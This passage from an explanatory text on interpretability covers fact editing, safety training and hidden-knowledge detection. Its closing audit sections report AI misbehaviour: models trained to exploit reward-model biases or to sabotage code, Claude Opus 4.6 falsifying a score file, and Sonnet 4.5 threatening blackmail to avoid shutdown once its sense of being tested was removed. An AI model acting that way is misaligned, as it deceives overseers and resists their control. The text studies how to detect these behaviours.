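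Meng and colleagues assembled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that models initially find unlikely. Each record also has reworded prompts and questions about neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer is true and should stay. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and on a neighbour if the old answer remains more probable. These are the success rates on 7,500 records in GPT-2 XL:

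| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Only ROME does well in all three columns. On GPT-J it scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was in neither the edit nor the prompt. The model still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

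The edit is much weaker on new wordings, which the scores don't show. The new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by 63 points on reworded prompts. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but tended to find it less fluent.

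Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at other layers and tokens. Generalisation and specificity were best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest feed-forward effects. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

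ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts thousands at once and spreads each across several layers. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, chosen because causal tracing suggested that feed-forward layers matter most there. For each fact, it finds the vector that the residual stream should hold at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, from 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes about equally. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer because every edit changes what later layers receive.

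Within a layer, the columns of $K_1$ are the new subjects' keys and those of $R$ are the changes they need. The update is

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ plays the role of $C$, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight old associations get against new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the two methods share one objective. ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT only minimises its error, which makes it possible to solve for a whole batch together.

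After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the difference was large:

| Method | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model whose preference no longer depends on the question should score 50% everywhere. ROME had begun to degrade at 32 edits. MEMIT kept most of its accuracy but lost about ten points on neighbouring subjects.

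### Why causal tracing fails to predict the best layer

In GPT-2 XL, the results of tracing and editing agreed when averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether they also agree for individual facts. They separately traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many of the strongest effects were outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit to layer 6 should work better on facts that trace to layer 6 than on facts that trace to layer 18.

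They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

A layer's tracing effect was the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five neighbouring feed-forward outputs centred on that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

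Those two percentages are less informative than they look, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from poor scores at the last layer, and the other layers differed too little for tracing to predict much. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and with methods that left more variation to explain. Across all the methods and tasks in their wider comparison, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

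The wider comparison included tasks that should have favoured tracing, such as erasing a known fact or strengthening it. The task closest to tracing was fact forcing, which trains the model to give the true answer even when noise corrupts the subject, as it does in tracing. In this task, tracing effects had a positive and statistically reliable relation to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

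The high scores at nearly every layer are stronger evidence against the original inference. ROME succeeded even in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact, so its success in layer 6 can't be evidence that layer 6 held the fact.

### Overriding a fact without finding it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers have written. The additive residual stream makes this easy. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 2 to a score for "Paris" at the tower's last token, that no layer adds anything for "Rome", and that later attention heads copy whichever score is higher. To put "Rome" ahead by 1, one can edit layer 6, which holds a third of the fact, or layer 12, which holds none of it:

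| Edited layer | It wrote (Paris, Rome) | It now writes | Total for Paris | Total for Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (2, 0) | (−1.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | (0, 0) | (−3.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Both edits change the layer's output by the same amount and have the same effect. In a purely additive model, the change an edit must make depends only on the sum of the layers' outputs, so neither the success nor the size of an edit shows which layers had stored "Paris". Real layers also respond to what earlier layers write, so the two edits would match only approximately, and an edit would fail if it were made at a layer after the attention heads have read the tower's position.

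ROME's second step makes the edit likely to override whatever the other layers write about Paris, because it searches for a $v_*$ that produces the new answer given everything else the model does. If such a vector exists, the third step inserts it using algebra that works for any linear map. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several linear maps in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, on the grounds that any of them can serve as an associative memory.

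Hase and colleagues point out a problem with their own explanation. Earlier work had found that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so where information enters the stream should matter. Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate swaps of neighbouring middle layers, which makes the problem less serious, at least for layers close together.

### Replies in defence of localisation

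Tracing also singled out the subject's last token, and Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. They add that nobody had tested this for individual facts, so the agreement between tracing and editing could again hold only on average.

Hase and colleagues favour the interpretation that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where the model's representations carry information about the answer, and editing finds where an intervention can best change the answer, so the two results can both be valid. But on this interpretation, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found, and Meng and colleagues introduced ROME to provide that confirmation.

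A further reply is that no single layer was supposed to hold the fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, and their appendix reports that restoring one feed-forward output generally had a negligible effect. The effects they published came from restoring ten layers at a time. If a fact is spread over ten layers, there is no good way to choose one to edit, and a per-layer trace is a poor guide. That fits the results of Hase and colleagues quite well, but it makes the localisation claim much weaker, because it places the fact in a region of the network at one token rather than in a specific layer.

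Garcia and colleagues still cite the editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers are where language models store facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes the usual target for edits as the second feed-forward matrix in early layers, with the key taken at the subject's last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states that this choice rests on causal tracing. Other studies choose the layer without causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, uses the default layer of a software toolkit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) defines the "decisive layer" as the one where an intervention steers the model best toward the new answer. This is a sensible engineering rule, but with the layer defined this way, it is circular to treat a successful edit as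 evidence that the layer stores the fact.

### What an edit fails to change

CounterFact tests whether neighbours of the subject keep their properties. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what happens to other facts connected with the edit. If Lionel Messi moves to another team, the league he plays in should change and his mother should not. Their benchmark draws 4,000 edits from Wikidata. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a low score can't be due to missing knowledge. The accuracy of the editing methods, averaged over the kinds of question, was between 38% and 66% depending on the model. These are ROME's results on GPT-2 XL for four kinds:

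| Question | Example after giving the singer Prince a new sibling | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |
| Logical consequences | Who are the new sibling's siblings? | 26.5% |
| Facts reached through the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% |
| Facts reached through the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |

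The first row contradicts the idea that an edit changes one fact and little else. This result follows from how ROME works. A name at the start of a sentence gives the same key whatever the question, so the edited layer always writes $v_*$ there. Only the term with "Prince is a" penalizes a $v_*$ that damages Prince's other properties, and it covers a single prompt. CounterFact hardly detects this problem because neighbouring subjects have different keys.

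The last row may be evidence about where the model uses a fact. A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince", so the model has to identify the founder first. It may do so in layers after the edited one or at another token, where the edit has no effect. The model could answer such questions before the edit, so if it retrieved Prince's siblings somewhere else, the fact was available in more than one place. Cohen and colleagues didn't trace these computations, so this is only one possible explanation.

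Failures in the other rows are harder to interpret. A model may have learned separately that Messi plays in Paris and that he lives there, and an accurate local edit to the first fact would then leave the second unchanged. However, in a sample of 200 wrong answers from an edited LLaMA model, only about 20% repeated the old answer. In 45% the model avoided answering, and in the rest it produced a wrong name or unrelated text.

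The edits generalised more reliably to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". At least 87% carried over to questions using these names in every setting. This suggests that the layer's keys represent the person more than the spelling, which would make sense if early layers have already combined the parts of a name.

Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The model could evidently draw many of the right conclusions from a fact in the prompt, so poor reasoning alone doesn't explain why it failed to draw them when the fact was edited into its weights.

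### Damage from successive edits

Because any two keys overlap a little, each edit slightly changes the layer's output for other subjects. Suppose each edit changes an unrelated output by 1% of its original length. If the changes point in random directions, 2,000 edits add up to about 45% of that length, since the sum of random changes grows with the square root of their number. If the changes all point in the same direction, they add up to 20 times the original length.

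*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that editing GPT-J one fact at a time caused both gradual and sudden damage. With both ROME and MEMIT, accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell steadily and the model forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. A single ROME edit could also disable the model. MEMIT was more robust to this, perhaps because it doesn't have to satisfy each new association exactly.

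Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the damage by restricting where an edit can write. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, it has no effect on any key in $K_0$, because

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0 = M_0$$

Such updates lie in what they call the null space of $K_0$. To find it, they collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Each eigenvector is a pattern of cell activity, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the stored keys use that pattern. They keep the patterns with eigenvalues close to zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and multiply every update by $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$. They also penalize updates that change the layer's output for the keys of earlier edits.

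In the two-cell layer, suppose all existing texts activate only the first cell. The projection then removes any change to the first cell's value and puts the whole change in the second cell's value, so the subject with key $(1, 1)$ gets its new output and the outputs for existing texts stay the same. If existing texts used both cells, the null space would be empty and no edit would be possible. Real keys use every pattern at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues discard only the patterns with eigenvalues above 0.01, which makes the protection approximate.

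They made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B and tested it on CounterFact:

| Method | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is a clear improvement, and the edited model's text remained nearly as varied as before. But accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by more than 21 points, even though the method is proven to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers only keys in the sample and eigenvalues of exactly zero, and a neighbour's key may meet neither condition. The gain also depends on the model, since MEMIT still scored 98.6% on edited prompts in GPT-J after the same number of edits.

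AlphaEdit's success counts against inferring where a fact was stored from where it can be edited. The method writes edits into patterns of activity that existing knowledge hardly uses, so its success is evidence that the layer has spare room, not of where the old fact was.

### Scores when the model writes freely

The usual benchmarks for editing methods are lenient. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Under standard editing tests, six methods averaged about 96% on the edited questions. When Llama 2 7B answered in the normal way, the average fell to 38.5%, with 58.5% for ROME and 55.2% for MEMIT.

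The standard tests help the model in two ways. Under "teacher forcing", it receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts each later one. If the target is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, it can still earn credit for the surname. The tests also cut the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything that follows. Yang and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time on Llama 3 8B. For ROME, removing teacher forcing lowered the score from 98.5% to 96.7% on bare questions and from 93.0% to 85.1% when the prompt included instructions. The cut-off mattered much more:

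| Prompt | Where the output ends | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | At the correct answer's length | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| Bare question | Where the model stops | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| Question with instructions | At the correct answer's length | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Question with instructions | Where the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Many edited models gave the right answer but then added text that made the response worse. One wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another replied that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". We would expect this repetition if a vector kept promoting the answer's tokens after the model had written them. However, an unedited model without training in conversation may also keep writing after a correct answer, so the edits may not be responsible for the whole drop.

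The results are clearer for longer sequences of edits. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, all three models tested answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With a form of fine-tuning that doesn't use the key-value algebra, they answered between 23% and 53% correctly, but the fine-tuning badly damaged unrelated knowledge. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

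*SCAN* (2026) selects sparse learned features instead of whole layers and handles sequences of edits better than earlier methods, reporting near-perfect scores after 1,000 edits. Its results also differ on where facts are. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, the features it selected for 1,000 facts were concentrated in two groups of layers, one shallow and one middle to deep. If both groups contribute to recall, editing only the shallow one would override only part of the process. But SCAN's high scores can't confirm that, for the same reason that ROME's couldn't.

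### What a successful edit proves about storage

An edit that works on many wordings and spares neighbouring subjects shows that the layer responds differently to this subject than to most others, and that later parts of the model use what the layer writes at the subject token to answer the question. In activation patching terms, the new vector is sufficient to produce the new answer. This supports a role for this position in recall and means that feed-forward layers can be used as a memory.

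A successful edit doesn't show that the layer contained the old answer, or that no other layer did. It also doesn't show that the new fact resembles one the model learned in training. A learned fact normally leaves the subject's other properties intact, and the model can use it to answer questions that never name the subject, but many inserted facts fail both tests.

Finding where the old fact was stored would require removing it without supplying a replacement. Even the erasure test by Hase and colleagues trains the weights to make the true answer unlikely. A layer can do this by writing something that counteracts "Paris" while other layers still promote it. A stricter test would delete only what a layer already writes about one subject, then check whether the model loses that subject's facts and keeps the others. A fact could survive the deletion because the layer never held it or because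 later layers provide a backup, so the test would also have to distinguish between these cases.

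## Using these methods to inspect what a model is doing

People who inspect a model usually have more practical questions than which weights hold a fact, such as whether safety training removed a behaviour or only hid it, whether an answer is made up, or whether the model is concealing something. Looking inside the model is worthwhile only if it answers these questions better than reading the model's output or asking it.

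### Tools that combine reading and changing

*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool for GPT-2 based on the idea that cells promote words. For each layer, it shows the top tokens before and after the feed-forward update, and the ten cells that dominated the update. Clicking on a cell shows the tokens its value promotes. The user can turn any cell off, which sets its coefficient to zero, or on, which gives it the coefficient of the layer's most dominant cell. The user can also search the top tokens of every value by keyword, without running any text through the model.

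One of their examples is the prompt "This book is for", which could continue with a purpose or a person. Through layer 11 of 24, the top tokens mostly concerned purposes, such as "sale" and "example". They then shifted toward readers. "Sale" was no longer the top token at layer 18, and by layer 20 the top tokens were "anyone", "beginners", "adults" and "readers". The final output would have shown only the end of this process. But the trace uses the logit lens, which has problems in early layers, and ten cells typically supply only about 5% of what a layer writes.

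The second example is an intervention. GPT-2 continued "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer", found two suitable cells among roughly 98,000, and turned them on. The top tokens became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". This lets the user control the output, but it doesn't explain the bias. The same two cells would probably promote software jobs after "My husband" too. To find what links "wife" to "nurse", one would patch activations between the two prompts.

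*LM Transparency Tool* (2024) shortens such searches by showing only the components relevant to a prediction. It also shows which attention heads and feed-forward neurons were responsible for each component's changes.

PatchLens, the browser tool from the Eiffel Tower example, lets users patch by dragging a vector from one prompt onto another. Lincroft and colleagues compared it with an interactive explanation of the transformer architecture in a study of 61 non-experts. PatchLens users answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, against 8.7 for the other group, a difference within the study's uncertainty. PatchLens users were much more likely to experiment, with 21 of 32 writing a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group.

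In an earlier workshop, a participant looking for gender stereotypes entered the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly before the final layer predicted "co", presumably for "copilot". The participant found this interesting but didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from one prompt. A general conclusion would require testing many prompts, layers and positions, whereas PatchLens deliberately patches only one vector in one pair of prompts.

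### Whether safety training removes toxic cells

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to make a model safer. It uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

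Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to the 24-layer GPT-2 with 24,576 such pairs. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text. To see whether the model had lost the ability to produce such text, they trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream and picked out the 128 values closest to the classifier's direction. Several of these promote insults such as "idiots" and "losers", and subtracting one from the last layer of the original model lowered the score to 0.305.

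DPO left these values almost unchanged. Every parameter of the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic cells had become less active, because tiny changes across many earlier cells shifted the residual stream away from the toxic cells' keys. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the keys of seven toxic cells by ten, and the toxicity score rose back to 0.458 with no loss of fluency. Someone who only sampled the trained model's output could easily have concluded that the toxicity was gone.

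Multiplying a key by ten doesn't change the sign of any dot product. Leaving biases aside, it therefore can't enlarge the region in which the cells are active, which is how Lee and colleagues describe this last step. In a GELU cell with a dot product of 0.2, it raises the coefficient from about 0.12 to 1.95, but if the dot product is −0.2, the coefficient stays slightly negative. So the experiment probably worked by amplifying cells that were still weakly active after training.

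It also doesn't follow that DPO worked by quietening these cells. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models. They took the 256 most toxic cells in each original model, set their coefficients to the averages from the DPO-trained version, and left everything else alone. These are the toxicity scores, which come from a different scoring tool than Lee and colleagues':

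| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic cells changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All helpful changes | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Classifier direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic cells account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small changes across the whole network. Some cells that push toward toxicity became less active, and others that push away from it became more active. The third row shows the effect of applying all the changes that reduced the toxic direction, which involved just over half of all cells. It leaves out the changes that worked the other way, so it isn't surprising that the effect exceeds DPO's in two models.

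Both studies can be right, because amplifying seven cells is enough to bring back toxic text in GPT-2, even though training had made the text less toxic mostly by other means. Someone who tracked only the cells with toxic top tokens would have missed nearly all of what DPO did to Llama. The simplest intervention in the table, subtracting the classifier's direction at the last layer, achieved between half and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity without identifying any cells.

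Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a check that takes even less computation and uses only the unembedding matrix. It finds the matrix's main directions and lists the tokens that score highest along each. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of these lists contained words that Miyashita considered unfit to print, both before and after post-training. Such lists are weak evidence about the model's behaviour, because every token has a column in the unembedding, even if the model never writes it. Readers also can't judge the unpublished lists without rerunning the analysis.

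### Cells that predict made-up answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for cells whose activity reveals that a model is making up an answer, known as hallucination. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. On the tokens of the answer itself, they measured each cell's share of what its layer wrote:

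$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\lVert m_i v_i \rVert}{\lVert \sum_j m_j v_j \rVert}$$

They trained a linear classifier on these shares, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The cells that kept a positive weight, fewer than one in a thousand, are the "H-Neurons". The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new answers, with the accuracy for the same number of random cells in brackets:

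| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% (62%) | 72% (56%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% (65%) | 69% (59%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% (56%) | 63% (53%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% (68%) | 67% (59%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The classifier was trained only on TriviaQA but generalises to other questions, though it scores 6 to 16 points lower on NQ-Open, another set of general questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name, it did very well for most models, but for Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than a classifier using random cells. The high scores on these questions may partly reflect whether the model answered or declined to answer, which anyone can see in the text. That would explain why random cells reach 81% in Mistral.

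In everyday use, a detector with 80% accuracy can give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 20% of right ones, and the model gets 10% of its answers wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector would flag 80 wrong ones and 180 right ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

The obvious alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, compared this with classifiers trained on the model's internal state. One classifier used logit lens features, such as the rank of the chosen token at each layer, and another used a whole residual-stream vector. This is how often each method correctly judged answers to TriviaQA questions:

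| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner outcome | 69.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ask the model after it answers | 78.9% | 59.9% | 76.2% | 72.7% |
| Logit lens features | 78.2% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 75.1% |
| Residual-stream vector | 75.9% | 67.9% | 78.5% | 78.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that asking the model works poorly, but their results clearly support this only for Llama 2. For Llama 3, asking worked slightly better than either classifier, and for Gemma, looking inside the model improved on asking by about two points. These numbers can't be compared with those of Gao and colleagues, because Gao and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Testing both methods on the same answers would show whether selecting a few cells works better than using the whole vector.

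Gao and colleagues also claim that the cells they identified help cause the behaviour. They multiplied the cells' activity by factors from 0 to 3, and larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's objections and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the cells encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of the truth. The trend was not smooth in every model, and they say that simply raising or lowering the cells' activity isn't enough to control hallucination.

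In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The classifier could still detect wrong answers. In Gemma, it ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one 81% of the time for trivia and 97% for biomedical questions, but only 63% for NQ-Open. The team counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of the classifier's success may come from recognising refusals.

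Switching off the selected neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia only slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues emphasise that the fall was statistically significant, but it was only one percentage point larger than the fall from random neurons. One would also hope that turning off "hallucination neurons" would make a model more accurate, not less. The result doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' account, because a model that guesses less often will refuse more often, and refusals counted as errors here. But it gives developers little reason to switch these neurons off.

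Cavus and colleagues mainly object that the classifier could have selected other cells instead. Of the 22 selected cells they found in Gemma across three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with cells that were not selected. The penalty makes this likely because it adds up the absolute weights. If two cells always behave identically, a classifier can give them the weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(0.5, 0.5)$ and make the same predictions with the same penalty of 1, so which cell gets selected is arbitrary. When Cavus and colleagues penalised squared weights instead, which favours spreading the weight evenly, at most a quarter of the originally selected cells were still among the top-ranked ones.

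The selection wasn't completely arbitrary, since the trivia and biomedical sets shared four cells out of 348,160, far more than chance would produce, although no cell was in all three sets. So the classifier detects something real about wrong answers, and the cells are a convenient sample of where that signal appears.

### Words a model has learned to conceal

An inspector can test for hallucination by checking the model's answer against a reference. Hidden knowledge is harder to study because normally nobody knows what is hidden, so researchers train a model to withhold information that they chose.

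*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) uses the logit lens to find the secret word in the game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a word without saying it. When the word was "smile", the logit lens gave it a high probability around layers 30 to 37 while the model was writing a hint. The study therefore reads off the most likely words at layer 32. It compares this with two methods that don't need access to the model's activations. One asks for the word in various ways, and the other starts the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" and lets the model finish.

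*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) widens the comparison to other secrets and methods. In one example, the model's activations contain strong signals for the female gender while it refuses to answer. Another method adds noise to the activations to try to disrupt whatever keeps the model from revealing the secret. The study tunes every method's settings on separate data. This matters for a lens because an inspector who already knows the secret can always find a layer that shows it.

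Taboo is a favourable test for a lens because the secret is a single word, the model has to use it to write good hints, and the inspector knows there is a secret. The hints are also meant to make the word guessable, so a person who only reads them may do as well as the lens. A concealed instruction would be harder to find, because it may not correspond to any one word and may have no effect on most prompts.

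### Alignment audits with the Jacobian lens

In an alignment audit, the inspector looks for bad intentions or dangerous tendencies in a model without knowing what form they take. Reading the model's activations is more useful if its written reasoning is hard to monitor, because the transcript may omit important steps.

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on two models that had been trained to misbehave. One had learned to cater to the biases of reward models, which are the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its readouts included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readouts included "secretly" and "trick". Anthropic reports that in a model trained to sabotage code, the readouts at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests included words such as "fraud" and "deliberately", even when the code looked normal. An unmodified model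 showed nothing similar on the same kind of request.

This is the most promising of the audit results, because the output revealed little and there was a normal model for comparison. The case of "reward" and "bias" is harder to assess, because the words could just as well indicate that the model is thinking about fairness in how people are rewarded as that it is exploiting a scoring system. Auditors who know how the model was trained can connect the words to exploiting a scoring system, but others might not.

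Anthropic also describes an example from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values, and "realistic" over the sentence in which it decided to make the edit. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model wanted the numbers to look plausible. Anyone who checked the model's actions would have seen it change the file, but the lens adds evidence that the model represented the edit as dishonest and hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

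In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens revealed information that could not be read from the output. In one staged test, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The unmodified model never resorted to blackmail. But before it had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair. When the researchers removed the lens directions associated with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

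Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. If so, the original test overstated how safe the model is. Anthropic's conclusion assumes that removing those directions only made the scenario seem real, but the removal could also have impaired the model's judgement more generally. Removing an equal number of unrelated directions would help distinguish between these explanations.

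Anthropic made all these findings about its own models, and outsiders can't repeat them on Claude because the lens requires access to the model's weights. Neel Nanda's replication on an open-weight model supports the method but doesn't confirm what the audits found. The tools for outside inspectors also require access to the weights. PatchLens runs on open models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, and it uses the ordinary logit lens because the Jacobian lens has to be fitted to each model separately.

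### False alarms and empty readouts

The same word can mean different things in a readout. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised a staged test, when Claude read search results meant to manipulate it, and when the sabotage-trained model began to answer a coding question. The first two cases indicate that the model judged its situation correctly, while the third indicates a harmful tendency. "Fictional" also appears when Claude plays a character. An automatic alarm for such words would go off very often, so an inspector has to read the context to know which alarms matter.

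Long transcripts also make it easy to find suspicious words by chance. Suppose one readout in 1,000 includes a word like "secretly" or "trick". A 500-token transcript read at 30 layers has 15,000 readouts, so about 15 would contain such a word even if the model were behaving normally. An inspector who chooses the words after seeing the readouts can find support for almost any suspicion. The evidence would be more convincing if the inspector fixed the list beforehand, counted how often the words appear for a normal model, and had someone judge the readouts without knowing which model they came from. Anthropic's comparison with an unmodified model addresses part of this problem.

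Developers can also change what appears in the lens through training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in its readouts. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so the improvement largely depended on them. Because training can put "honest" into a readout, the word's presence is poor evidence that a model is honest. Training aimed at clean readouts might also remove the warning signs without changing the behaviour.

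An empty readout is even weaker evidence. The lens did not show the character count that Sonnet 4.5 needed to break lines correctly, and it shows nothing intelligible in the first third of the layers. Two mathematical studies help explain what else it could miss. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions that have a large, consistent effect on the output across contexts, and proves that a direction it selects can account for arbitrarily little of the variation in the model's activations. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the derivatives used to compute the lens are concentrated in certain pairs of positions. It proposes averaging over only the strongest pairs, arguing that the rest are mostly noise.

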